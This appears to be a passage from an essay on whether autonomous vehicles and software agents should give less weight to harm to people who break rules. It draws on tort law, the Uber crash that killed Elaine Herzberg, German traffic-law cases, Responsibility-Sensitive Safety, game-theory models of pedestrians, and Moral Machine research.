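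Utilitarians can easily accept a duty to plan around wrongdoers. For them, another person's wrongdoing is one more cause of harm, like ice on the road, and people should take a precaution if the harm it prevents outweighs its burden. The duty is harder to accept for theorists who think tort law exists to redress violations of rights. If someone is entitled to do something, it is hard to see how a stranger's decision to do wrong could make it negligent. The wrongdoer would then be reducing the liberty of someone who had done nothing wrong. Hurd grants that the Hand formula already troubles these theorists, because it seems to permit violations of rights for overall benefit. She considers the duty to plan around wrongdoers a subtler but more significant problem.

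In *LeRoy Fibre Co. v. Chicago, Milwaukee & St. Paul Railway* (1914), a company had stacked flax straw on its own land beside a railway, and sparks from a carelessly operated locomotive set fire to it. The railway argued that the company had been negligent to put the straw there. The US Supreme Court disagreed and held that an owner may assume that a railway will obey the law and need not leave part of his land unused in case it doesn't.

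Without some limit, a duty to plan around wrongdoers has absurd results. Suppose a woman walks home through a park where robbers are active, which exposes her to an expected loss of $20, when a taxi would cost $15. Under the Hand formula she is careless to walk, because the taxi costs less than the expected loss. A court that applied this duty consistently could therefore reduce the damages she recovers from a robber. If the robbers moved into the surrounding streets, she would have to stop walking there too, so she would lose more of her freedom as other people behaved worse.

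Hurd accepts that people sometimes have a duty to avert others' wrongs, but she distinguishes these cases from ones in which tort law enforces virtue instead. For instance, a generous landowner might move his straw to spare the neighborhood a fire, but that doesn't mean he wrongs the railway by leaving it there.

The delivery company has a duty to slow down, for a reason that rights theorists can accept. Unlike the woman in the park, who endangers nobody else, the company sends a heavy vehicle through places where people walk. If the vehicle hits someone, the company has caused the injury itself. Its duty to slow down is therefore a duty not to kill people, and a pedestrian's minor traffic violation doesn't give it permission to kill them. This is the best reply to Hurd's worry for vehicles, but it works less well for landlords, who don't themselves injure their tenants.

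Steel (2025) argues in *Private Right and Public Right* that a law requiring people to bear only minimal burdens to save a life does not treat them as mere instruments for the welfare of others, because an instrument could be made to bear any burden. A duty to spend $2 on slowing down at one crossing likewise leaves the company free to run its business, while a duty to drive at 6 miles an hour everywhere would not.

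Even where Hurd's objection succeeds, it doesn't justify giving less weight to harm to people who break rules. It concerns who should bear the burden of precautions (B in the Hand formula) and gives no reason to think that the victim's injury (L) matters less.

### Elaine Herzberg's death

Uber's test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, in Tempe in March 2018. She was 360 feet from the nearest crosswalk, on a stretch of road that pedestrians had crossed before, according to Streetsblog USA. The vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV, approached at about 44 miles an hour. The table shows how its software interpreted her, based on the timeline in the NTSB report.

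| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to be |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Traveling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | Alternately in the next lane and standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
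| 2.5 | Bicycle | Traveling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

Whenever the software changed its classification of an object, it stopped using its record of where the object had been. It therefore treated a woman walking across the road as a series of new objects, none of which was crossing. It predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, when stopping in time would have required harder braking than its designers allowed. They had also programmed it to wait one second before braking in an emergency, in case the alarm was false. After that second, it planned only a gradual slowdown, because full braking could no longer prevent the crash. The SUV hit her at 39 miles an hour.

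The NTSB gave three reasons for the failure to predict her path. The software never recognized her as a pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, and the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians." The assumption that people cross at crosswalks was therefore only one cause of the bad prediction. The one-second delay was unrelated to jaywalking and could also have killed someone on a crosswalk.

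Uber had good reason to expect pedestrians to cross midblock, as Herzberg did. Its test vehicles had driven that route about 50,000 times, and their operators reported that pedestrians occasionally did this. Uber also trained the operators to deal with jaywalkers. It relied on the operators to handle violations that the software didn't anticipate, but the operator on this trip was streaming a video. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

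The SUV's built-in emergency braking system, made by Volvo, might also have saved her. Uber had it switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, its system avoided a collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse. Still, because it was designed to brake for pedestrians on a collision course, it would probably have protected her better than Uber's software did.

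After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. The new version also kept an object's history when the object's classification changed, and it braked in emergencies even if braking could only make a collision less severe. None of these changes placed a higher value on a jaywalker's life, but according to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new version would have begun braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before the original impact.

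### When a bad forecast looks like a discount

A vehicle that underestimates how many people will break the rules can drive exactly like one that gives less weight to harming them. Slowing down at the illegal crossing costs $2 and prevents $10 of expected harm. A vehicle that underestimates the number of illegal crossers by a factor of ten calculates that slowing down prevents only $1 of harm. A vehicle that estimates the number correctly but gives the crossers a weight of 0.1 also arrives at $1. Neither vehicle slows down, so both kill the same number of people.

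An engineer could tell an agent with a bad forecast from one that discounts harm to rule-breakers by giving both the correct number of crossers. The agent with the bad forecast would then slow down, but the other would not, because its forecast was already correct.

This test examines only the finished software, but a discount can enter earlier, when a company chooses sensors or decides which errors to fix. If correcting the forecast would cost $3 million and save one life, a company that gives a jaywalker's death a weight of 0.1 leaves the error in place. Anyone who reads the code will find a bad forecast but no discount. There is no evidence that Uber made such a calculation, but it knew about midblock crossings, which makes it harder to describe their omission as an innocent mistake about probabilities.

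Some developers have suggested that pedestrians should adapt to self-driving cars. Borenstein, Herkert and Miller (2020), in *Autonomous vehicles and the ethical tension between occupant and non-occupant safety*, discuss the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng's advice to people near these cars: "Please be lawful and please be considerate." The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that self-driving cars were supposed to eliminate traffic deaths, and that Ng was now promising this only if everyone learned to behave differently. Borenstein and his coauthors agree that pedestrians have responsibilities, but they think developers would be wrong to make pedestrians primarily responsible for their own safety around the cars.

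They raise a similar concern about a proposal for cyclists to carry electronic devices that vehicles can detect. If designers rely on the devices, a cyclist who forgets hers, or can't afford one, could be in more danger than before the devices existed.

### The principle of trust

Under the *principle of trust* in German traffic law, road users who obey the rules may expect others not to endanger traffic by breaking them, unless the visible situation gives them reason to think otherwise. Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice (BGH), explains the limits of this principle in *Schadensersatz nach unfallbedingter Kollision eines Fahrzeugs mit Fußgänger* (2023), a decision about a pedestrian's claim for damages.

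Late one evening in June 2014, a man started to cross a two-lane road on a bridge. A car coming from his right hit him in the far lane and severely injured him. He accepted half the blame and sued for half his losses. The appeal court rejected his claim because it thought the driver could trust him to stop in the middle and let the car pass, and so did not have to react until he crossed the center line. By then, the driver could no longer avoid him.

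The BGH held that this stretched the principle of trust too far. Drivers must watch the whole width of the road. They need not expect an adult to step out just in front of them, or a pedestrian who has stopped in the middle to suddenly walk on, unless something gives them reason to doubt that the person will behave properly. But the appeal court had found that this man was running and never stopped, and it had found no sign that he had seen the car. The driver therefore had to allow for the man continuing to run, even though that would violate his duty to watch for traffic.

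The driver's side had argued that the man was running, which made him look more careless, but the BGH treated his running as a reason for the driver to take more care. An expert put the man's speed at 12 to 18 kilometers an hour, and the road was about 12.5 meters wide, so he would have needed roughly 1.3 to 1.9 seconds to reach the center line. A driver who reacted when the man left the curb would have had that much more time to brake than one who waited until he reached the center line. The BGH sent the case back without deciding who should pay. The appeal court had not determined whether an oncoming van had blocked the driver's view.

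Austria's traffic code (*§ 3 StVO 1960*, reproduced online by JUSLINE) lets road users trust others to follow the rules, unless they ought to assume that they are dealing with certain vulnerable people. These include children, people with a white cane or yellow armband that indicates impaired vision, people with an obvious physical impairment, and people whose conspicuous behavior shows that they can't understand the dangers of traffic. German law also requires special care around children, older people and people who need help.

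The right to assume that others will obey the rules can end during an encounter. Austria's Supreme Court held in OGH (1970) that a driver with a green light may trust pedestrians not to cross against the red. But once an old woman stepped into the road against the signal, the driver could no longer rely on that assumption.

These rules require more care toward a known rule-breaker because they treat a visible violation as evidence that the person may be in danger. Giving less weight to harm to rule-breakers would instead reduce the care an agent takes. By the BGH's reasoning, a driver who saw Herzberg walking steadily across several lanes could not have relied on her to stop before she reached the SUV's lane. An attentive driver could have seen that she kept walking, though not that her blood contained a high level of methamphetamine, which the NTSB thought might have impaired her judgment.

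The principle of trust is less helpful when people are out of sight. The girl in *Jackson* could not be seen until she ran out from behind the minibus, but the minibus was a good reason to expect children. For machines, trust should end once a carefully designed vehicle would have detected the danger. Otherwise, the principle would reward poor sensors, as section 480 does.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

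Mobileye, an Israeli company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology, turned assumptions like these into mathematics. Its researchers Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua proposed *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) in 2017. One of its formulas gives the minimum safe distance between a vehicle and the one ahead of it:

d = v₁t + ½at² + (v₁ + at)² ÷ (2b) − v₂² ÷ (2c)

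Here v₁ is the speed of the vehicle behind and v₂ the speed of the one ahead. The vehicle behind takes time t to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b. The formula assumes that the vehicle ahead never brakes harder than c. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Suppose both vehicles are traveling at 13.4 meters per second (30 miles an hour), t is half a second, a is 2 meters per second squared, b is 5 and c is 8. The minimum safe distance is then about 16.5 meters. If the vehicle ahead instead hits a truck and stops dead, the last term disappears and the vehicle behind would need about 28 meters. A designer who chooses c is therefore deciding which behavior to guard against, and someone has to make a similar choice for every kind of road user. A vehicle that assumed pedestrians never move faster than 6 kilometers an hour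 would have been unprepared for the man on the German bridge. The engineering standard IEEE 2846, published in 2022, identifies the assumptions developers should consider, but developers choose the values themselves.

Under RSS, a vehicle may not hit someone just because that person broke a rule. One of its principles is that a driver has right of way only when other people give it. Another requires a vehicle to avoid a crash if it can do so without causing a different one. But RSS guarantees only that a vehicle that follows it will not cause a crash, provided its assumptions hold. The vehicle may still be in one. A company that mainly wanted to avoid blame might be satisfied with that guarantee, even if its vehicles regularly hit people whose behavior fell outside the assumptions.

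### A duty of care toward people who break the rules

Chris Gerdes, a mechanical engineer at Stanford who worked with Ford on this problem, thinks how a vehicle behaves when others break the rules should be designed deliberately. In the Stanford HAI interview *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), he describes RSS as a set of distances that would prevent all collisions if everyone kept them. He points out that when someone doesn't, the vehicle will still do something, whether or not anyone planned it.

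Gerdes proposes that automated vehicles obey traffic law unless they must break it to avoid a collision. For example, a vehicle may cross a double yellow line to avoid a cyclist if nothing is coming the other way. If another driver runs a red light, the vehicle still owes that driver a duty of care, and must do everything physically possible to avoid a collision "without dragging anybody else into it." It may not swerve into a law-abiding driver, even if that crash seems likely to do less harm. Gerdes also thinks no system could reliably predict such harms in an instant.

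Like Hölzer's default of braking, this approach leads to the same result as Kauppinen's view for the three reckless students but probably not for the lost marathon runners. Gerdes's rule depends on who violated a duty to other road users, which a vehicle can judge more easily than what someone knew.

Gerdes doesn't give harm to rule-breakers less weight, but a strict version of his rule can protect them less than a much lower weight would. For example, a vehicle might be able to save a careless cyclist only by scraping a car in the next lane, which would cause $2,000 of damage and almost certainly hurt nobody. An agent that gives the cyclist's life a weight of 0.1 still values it at $1 million, so it scrapes the car. Under a rule that never allows a vehicle to involve a third party, the vehicle would let the cyclist die. A sensible version of the rule would need an exception for trivial harm,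 so designers would have to make some of the comparisons that Gerdes hopes to avoid.

Gerdes says the duty of care consists largely of simple requirements, such as keeping a safe distance and driving at a "reasonable and prudent speed." Whether the delivery vehicle should slow down at the illegal crossing depends on what speed counts as reasonable and prudent. Lord Tyre's reasoning in *Jackson* suggests that a prudent speed allows for people who cross foolishly.

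### Careful and competent drivers

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to draw up safety principles aimed at making authorized automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That is a higher standard than the average driver meets, since some drivers are drunk or looking at their phones. In June 2025, the government asked for evidence about what the principles should contain and said it aimed to implement the act in the second half of 2027.

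*Jackson* shows that a careful and competent driver doesn't assume everyone will obey the rules, but even such a driver reacts more slowly than a machine. The act allows a higher standard, so regulators could require machines to use their faster reactions.

An overall level of safety can also hide a discount on harm to people who break rules. If a fleet kills ten fewer passengers but five more jaywalkers each year than careful human drivers would, it is safer overall. Regulators would notice the extra jaywalker deaths only if they counted them separately.

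### What robotaxis do now

Safety statistics rarely separate pedestrians who follow the rules from those who break them. In 2025, researchers at Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, compared 56.7 million miles of its driverless travel with human driving in the same cities and found that its vehicles had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. That figure combines all pedestrians, so it can't show whether the vehicles protect jaywalkers as well as they protect people on crosswalks. Still, a reduction that large would be surprising if they took little care around jaywalkers.

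On January 23, 2026, a child ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and a Waymo vehicle hit the child, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the vehicle detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 miles an hour to less than 6 before the impact. Based on its model, the company said, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles an hour.

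If those figures are right, the vehicle braked well for someone who had run out without warning, but it may still have been going too fast at 17 miles an hour. Braking distance increases with the square of speed, so a vehicle that started at about 16 miles an hour and braked equally hard could have stopped in the same distance. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, opened an investigation into whether the vehicle had been cautious enough, given that it was near a school at drop-off time, with children around.

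## Whether protecting rule-breakers encourages rule-breaking

A pedestrian who knows that a vehicle will always stop for her has little reason to wait for it. If agents reliably protect people who break rules, more people may break them, and everyone else will face delays. Someone who believes that a jaywalker's life matters as much as anyone's could therefore still favor giving less weight to harm to jaywalkers, because fear of injury would keep people out of the road.

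### A game of chicken at the curb

Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, imagines Manhattan in 2050, gridlocked because pedestrians cross wherever they like. He thinks pedestrians and cars play something like the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. Today pedestrians usually give way, even when they have the right of way, because they have more to lose and the driver may be drunk or distracted. But they could count on a driverless car that always obeys the law to stop, as long as it had room to brake. For the car's passenger, he writes, the trip would be like driving through "unaccompanied five-year-old children" (quoted in UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*).

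In one game-theory model, a pedestrian weighs the benefit of crossing quickly against the chance of injury. An economics blog post, *Autonomous cars, pedestrians, and the game of chicken* (2019), illustrates this kind of game with simple payoffs.

| | Car goes | Car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian goes | Pedestrian −5, car −3 | Pedestrian 3, car 1 |
| Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian 1, car 3 | Both 0 |

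This game has two stable outcomes. Either the car goes and the pedestrian waits, or the pedestrian goes and the car waits. In both, neither side would gain by changing only its own choice. Traffic rules and local customs usually determine which one occurs. But if the car is certain to stop, the pedestrian gets 3 by going and 0 by waiting, so she always goes.

Millard-Ball expects one of three results, according to Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles*. Pedestrians may take over city centers, with cars dropping people off at the edges. Governments may respond with fences, tickets and more liability for jaywalkers. Or people may keep driving themselves because driverless cars are too slow.

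The first result isn't obviously bad. Suppose a pedestrian saves a minute by crossing now instead of waiting, and each driver who stops for her, alone in the car, loses ten seconds. If everyone's time is worth the same, crossing wastes time overall only if it holds up more than six such drivers, so on a quiet street the jaywalker may save more time than the drivers lose.

### A small chance of not stopping

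Fox, Camara and Markkula (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, modelled the game of chicken as a series of moves, which they called *Sequential Chicken*. A car and a pedestrian each move along a line of squares toward the point where their paths cross. On every turn, both choose simultaneously whether to advance one square or two. Going slowly takes more time, but both lose much more if they reach the crossing point together.

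Working backward from that point gives the best strategy at each distance. If the two are equally placed, each is more likely to slow down as they get closer, but neither is ever certain to, so the best strategies include a small chance of a collision.

Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, explain why an engineer might want a vehicle that doesn't always yield. One that always yields could stop completely in a busy area, which roboticists call the *freezing robot problem*. One that occasionally doesn't yield poses a credible threat, so some pedestrians wait and it keeps moving. But Camara and Fox call deliberately provoking crashes undesirable and unethical, and they warn that a death the programmers had planned for might legally count as murder. They prefer milder penalties, such as driving close enough to make people uncomfortable.

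A moderate discount doesn't create this threat. As calculated earlier, a vehicle that detects someone in the road brakes unless the weight w is below about 0.0002. A man who steps out in plain view, with enough room for the vehicle to stop, can therefore still make it stop even if it gives him a weight of 0.1. The discount mostly endangers people the vehicle can't see in time, such as a child who steps out from behind a parked van and isn't trying to make it stop.

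A discount hidden in software also can't deter pedestrians, because they don't know about it. A company could announce the discount, but the announcement would give a victim's lawyer strong evidence against the company. Pedestrians would also have to recognize the company's vehicles. According to TransportXtra's *Self driving cars will pave way for people friendly streets*, Millard-Ball similarly qualifies his own prediction, conceding that people will change their behavior only if they can tell which cars are driverless, or if few human drivers remain.

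### Responding to a risk of 3 in 100 million

If crossing now saves a pedestrian time worth 30 cents and a fatal collision costs $10 million, any risk of death above 3 in 100 million should deter her. That seems to favor using the threat of a collision as a deterrent, since so small a risk would hurt very few people.

But nobody could perceive a risk that small. Someone who crossed four times a day for 60 years at that risk would have about a 1 in 380 chance of dying, so she couldn't learn how large the risk was from her own experience. Deterrence depends on what people believe the risk is, and their guesses could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand. They will wait even for a perfectly safe vehicle if they overestimate the risk, and may die crossing if they underestimate it.

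A delivery vehicle that doesn't slow down at the illegal crossing adds a risk of one in a million, assuming one person crosses for each passing vehicle. That is more than 30 times the risk that should deter someone who gains 30 cents by crossing there. Anyone who knew the risk and weighed it correctly would already be using the crosswalk. The people still crossing are mostly those who misjudge the danger, have an urgent reason to cross, or can't weigh the risk because they are drunk, confused or very young. The added risk therefore falls on people it doesn't deter. The girl in *Jackson v Murray* ran in front of a car going about 50 miles an hour, a far greater danger than a discount would add at the illegal crossing.

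Slowing down doesn't remove all the risk of crossing, either. If even a one in ten million chance of death remains, the pedestrian is accepting $1 of expected harm to save 30 cents, so a well-informed person would still wait.

Suppose instead that not slowing down deters some people from crossing outside the crosswalk. Over a million trips, slowing down costs $2 million and prevents one death, valued at $10 million. If the vehicles don't slow down and a share d of the crossers use the crosswalk instead, the deaths cost $10 million × (1 − d), and the people who change their route lose time worth $300,000 × d. Not slowing down has the lower total cost only if d is above about 82%.

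If the threat were that effective, an impartial agent choosing a speed for all its trips would also choose not to slow down, because there would be so few people left to hit. Deterrence therefore affects the forecast of how many people will cross, which is part of the probability P. Someone who also lowers w to deter people counts the same effect twice.

### When both sides can take care

Economists have studied which liability rules give both injurers and victims a reason to be careful when both can help prevent an accident. Steven Shavell and, separately, William Landes and Richard Posner developed the standard analysis.

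Suppose it costs $2 for a vehicle to slow down and 30 cents' worth of time for a pedestrian to look carefully before crossing. The expected harm is $10 if neither takes care, $4 if only the pedestrian does, $3 if only the vehicle does, and 50 cents if both do. Adding the costs of care gives totals of $10, $4.30, $5 and $2.80, so it is best for both to take care. The table shows what happens if everyone responds only to money and courts set the right standards.

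| Rule | Vehicle slows | Pedestrian looks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company never pays | No | Yes | $4.30 |
| Company always pays in full | Yes | No | $5.00 |
| Company pays if it was negligent | Yes | Yes | $2.80 |
| Company always pays, unless the pedestrian was careless | Yes | Yes | $2.80 |

A defense based on the victim's fault is useful when the company would otherwise pay for every accident, because a pedestrian who could count on full compensation would have less reason to look. When the company pays only if it is negligent, the defense isn't needed in this example. The company slows down to avoid liability, so the pedestrian bears any remaining loss and has a reason to look.

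The risk of physical injury also deters people in a way that the risk of property damage doesn't. The analysis treats $10 million as full compensation for a death, but the pedestrian who dies never receives it, and most people would not give up a leg for the sum a court would award. Even a pedestrian who could collect full damages would therefore have a strong reason to look before crossing. The worry that protection makes people careless is more serious for a company that leaves its goods in the road.

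Donald Wittman extended the analysis to care that people take in sequence, including last clear chance. Once a pedestrian has carelessly stepped out, only the driver can still easily prevent a collision, so the law should preserve the driver's reason to brake while also giving pedestrians a reason not to step out. Fining the pedestrian achieves both. Discounting harm to the pedestrian would deter stepping out only by making the vehicle less careful, which gives up the precaution still available after the pedestrian's mistake.

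### What people do around driverless cars

The evidence on whether people take advantage of driverless cars is mixed and depends on how researchers study the question. *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025) reviews two studies of real behavior. In one, from 2016, most pedestrians who met a car that appeared to have no driver stepped out in front of it without hesitation, though they were more cautious if it drove aggressively. In the other, from 2020, researchers found no discernible difference in how pedestrians behaved around driverless and human-driven vehicles.

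Surveys disagree too. *Wait or cross?* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which 493 Australians were more willing to cross in risky situations in front of driverless vehicles than human-driven ones. But in *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025), only one of 153 people surveyed (0.65%) would have crossed immediately in front of a driverless vehicle. The share rose to 8.5% when the vehicle had an external display to communicate with pedestrians. People may take more chances as they become surer of what a vehicle will do, as Millard-Ball's model predicts, but most of these respondents still wanted to see the vehicle slow down or stop, or to be sure it had detected them.

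In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tested Sequential Chicken with a real vehicle. They asked 27 people to walk across its path 20 times each. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 meters per second, a passenger could cut its power at any moment, and the participants had to take unusually small steps. Pedestrians got through first in 57% of the conflicts.

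The passenger made three emergency stops. The participants in those stops all said afterward that they had been deliberately testing the passenger and would have been less aggressive without the passenger as a safeguard. So a few people exploited a guarantee of safety, though the machine moved far slower than walking pace.

The model fitted the results best when it assumed that people would accept only three seconds of delay to avoid a collision, or possibly just an uncomfortably close approach. In earlier virtual-reality experiments that Camara and Fox describe, participants cared far more about avoiding a crash than about saving time. The three-second figure probably reflects how harmless the slow vehicle seemed, so it would be a mistake to base a delivery van's behavior on it. The model may also describe ordinary traffic poorly. Such models assume that behavior settles into a stable outcome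 called a Nash equilibrium, but a 2023 paper by Kalantari, Yang and colleagues is titled *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings Are Not in Line With the Nash Equilibrium*.

Today's robotaxis don't always yield to pedestrians. Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, recorded more than a dozen Waymo vehicles in a week that failed to stop for him at a marked crosswalk in San Francisco, according to Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*. Waymo told him that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will cross. Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop for Pedestrians in Crosswalks* quotes him as writing that he could have made the cars stop by darting into the street. Fowler was obeying the law, but the cars' behavior gave him a reason to cross more recklessly. A vehicle that drives assertively to discourage jaywalkers can easily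 discourage people on crosswalks too.

Waymo aims for some assertiveness, partly to make its cars more predictable, according to WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets*. Some of this assertiveness threatens nobody. For example, The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) describes how the cars now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck instead of waiting behind it indefinitely.

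Even if pedestrians have become bolder, the cars still have an overall safety advantage. Researchers found that Waymo's vehicles had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, according to Streetsblog SF's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026). But a car's caution may lead to crashes for other drivers, as well as delays. *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (Metzger, 2026) reports that a human driver rear-ended a Waymo that, according to the company, was yielding to a pedestrian. Police cited the human driver for following too closely.

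### People who block robotaxis

Some people stop driverless cars on purpose. Denver police believe one man has egged Waymo's vehicles about 30 times since September 2026 (Stumpf, *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*). He pulls his Toyota in front of them and then sets out traffic cones, which the vehicles treat as marking places they may not enter (Tangermann, 2026, *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*).

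The man is exploiting the vehicles' caution, but giving less weight to harm to him wouldn't stop him. Cleaning the cars cost Waymo up to $2,000. At a weight of 0.1, his death would still count as a $1 million loss, so a vehicle that discounted it would stay put, as an impartial one would.

Passengers can suffer more than delay. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, reports that two vandals attacked a Waymo in San Francisco for about ten minutes while Sherman Watson sat inside. He couldn't honk the horn or get customer service to move the car, and he thought his life was in danger as the vandals shattered the windshield.

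Watson needed a horn, a quick response from the company and a car that would drive off if the way was clear. None of these requires giving less weight to the vandals' safety. If the vandals had been about to kill him, the ordinary rules on defending a person's life would already have applied.

### Deterrents that don't injure anyone

In both cities, the cars' cameras should have made prosecution easy. Denver police have photos and video of the man with the eggs, but the district attorney's office said it didn't believe he had committed a crime, because there was no damage. The office has since begun collecting evidence of possible damage and looking for a legal way to stop him. In San Francisco, Waymo refused to give Watson the footage, saying his request had no proper legal justification. Police couldn't seek a warrant for it unless Waymo wanted to press charges.

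Waymo could have strengthened deterrence there with almost no effort by helping the police. In an earlier, more serious case, prosecutors charged another San Francisco man in 2025 with felony vandalism over four incidents involving Waymo's vehicles.

Fines can deter ordinary jaywalkers if people expect to pay them. A $250 fine outweighs a gain of 30 cents only if the chance of being fined is at least 1 in 833. Even if each New Yorker had crossed illegally only once in 2023, the chance of a summons would have been about 1 in 17,000. The police would have had to write about 20 times as many summonses to reach 1 in 833.

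Cameras could make fines nearly certain, and then a 31-cent fine would be enough. Camara and Fox mention reports that Shenzhen, in China, has tried using face recognition to fine jaywalkers. But such a system identifies everyone who walks down the street, including people who have done nothing wrong. A city may also legalize jaywalking, as New York did. A delivery company shouldn't then use its vehicles' speed to enforce a rule that the city has abolished.

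Street design reduces what people gain by breaking the rule. If a pedestrian signal changes after 20 seconds instead of 60, crossing against it saves time worth 10 cents instead of 30. A new crosswalk also helps people who wouldn't have weighed the risk, such as children. Millard-Ball mentions streets designed mainly for people on foot, and also fences along the sidewalk, which keep traffic moving but can send pedestrians on long detours. The choice between them depends on whose time the city wants to save, and the vehicle can give everyone's safety full weight either way.

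### Software agents that never retaliate

A software agent that never reacts to being cheated invites the same kind of exploitation. Suppose a purchasing agent buys a $100 part from the same seller every month. The seller makes $15 on a good part and can save another $10 by sending a worse one. If the agent keeps buying, the seller gains $120 a year by cheating. If it changes suppliers after the first bad part, the seller gains $10 once and loses its $15 profit every month after that.

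An agent can take its business away from a supplier that cheats without giving less weight to harm to that supplier, because an honest supplier gains the business that the cheat loses. The political scientist Robert Axelrod found something similar around 1980, when he ran tournaments between computer programs that played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. The winner, Tit for Tat, cooperated on the first move and then copied the other program's previous move. It retaliated only by withholding cooperation, and it resumed cooperating as soon as the other program did.

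An agent that cares about the other side is open to another kind of pressure. A seller might say that his business will fail unless the agent pays $1,100 for a part worth $800, much as a pedestrian steps into the road to force a car to stop. If the agent believes him and gives his losses full weight, it may pay. More sellers will then learn to tell the same story. The agent can avoid this with a policy of not raising its offer in response to claims it can't check. The policy may be harsh on an honest seller, but it doesn't treat his losses as less important than anyone else's.

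Developers have reason to take such exploitation more seriously online than on the road. A dishonest seller can open a thousand accounts and try a different trick with each, at little cost and no physical risk. But a purchasing agent also has a wider range of harmless responses than a vehicle does. It can withhold payment, dispute a charge, or report the incident to the marketplace with evidence.

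## How people and language models treat rule-breakers in experiments

If a driverless car must hit either someone crossing legally or someone crossing illegally, most people would have it hit the illegal crosser. The best-known evidence comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that Edmond Awad and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2018. Visitors to its website made about 40 million decisions. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* reports 1.3 million respondents from 233 countries and territories.

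Each visitor saw 13 dilemmas in which a driverless car can stay in its lane and kill one group or swerve and kill another. Either both groups are pedestrians or one is inside the car. The experiment used twenty kinds of character, including girls, doctors, criminals and dogs. It also varied whether pedestrians were crossing with the signal, against it, or where there was no signal.

According to *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, sparing the law-abiding was the fourth strongest of nine preferences, after sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. It ranked just ahead of sparing people of high social status.

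Researchers measure each preference by how much a feature raises the chance that people spare a group, averaged over the dilemmas' other features. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) gives human figures of about 0.6 for sparing humans over pets, 0.5 for the young over the old, 0.3 to 0.4 for the lawful over the unlawful, and 0.1 for pedestrians over passengers. If one group is crossing legally and the other illegally, a figure of 0.35 means that people spare the legal crossers about two times in three. The remaining third includes many dilemmas in which another factor, such as a larger group, favored the illegal crossers.

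Awad and colleagues found that the strength of the preferences varied between Western, Eastern and Southern groups of countries. People in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more lenient toward pedestrians who crossed illegally. A company that wanted to use public opinion to decide how much less weight to give harm to rule-breakers would need to choose whose opinion to use, and might end up with a different weight in each country.

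### How large a discount do people want?

The Moral Machine's results don't show how much less weight people give to harm to rule-breakers. In a choice between one life and another, as in Kauppinen's case of Jerry and Janey, a weight of 0.99 leads to the same choice as a weight of 0.1.

Varying the number of people on each side helps show how much weight participants give to lawbreakers. Anyone who would rather kill one law-abiding person than ten lawbreakers gives each lawbreaker more than a tenth of the weight they give a law-abiding person. In *A Study of Common Principles for Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas*, participants thought it more moral to spare one law-abiding pedestrian at the roadside than one person who had suddenly stepped out illegally. But when ten people stepped out, participants thought it more moral to swerve and save them.

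A question about five lawbreakers would be more useful for the delivery company. The threshold at its illegal crossing is a weight of 0.2, and at that weight five lawbreakers count as much as one other person.

Even then, the answer would apply to the crossing only if people give harm to a lawbreaker the same weight when sparing him means losing $2 as when it means someone else dies. They have good reason to weigh it differently in the two cases.

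Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, studied a situation closer to everyday driving. They showed 1,807 Germans a driverless car traveling between two other road users and let them move it left or right in 99 steps. A collision was very unlikely but always fatal, and the chance of one was lowest in the middle position. People moved the car away from the vehicle with more passengers, accepting a slightly higher chance of a crash to endanger fewer people.

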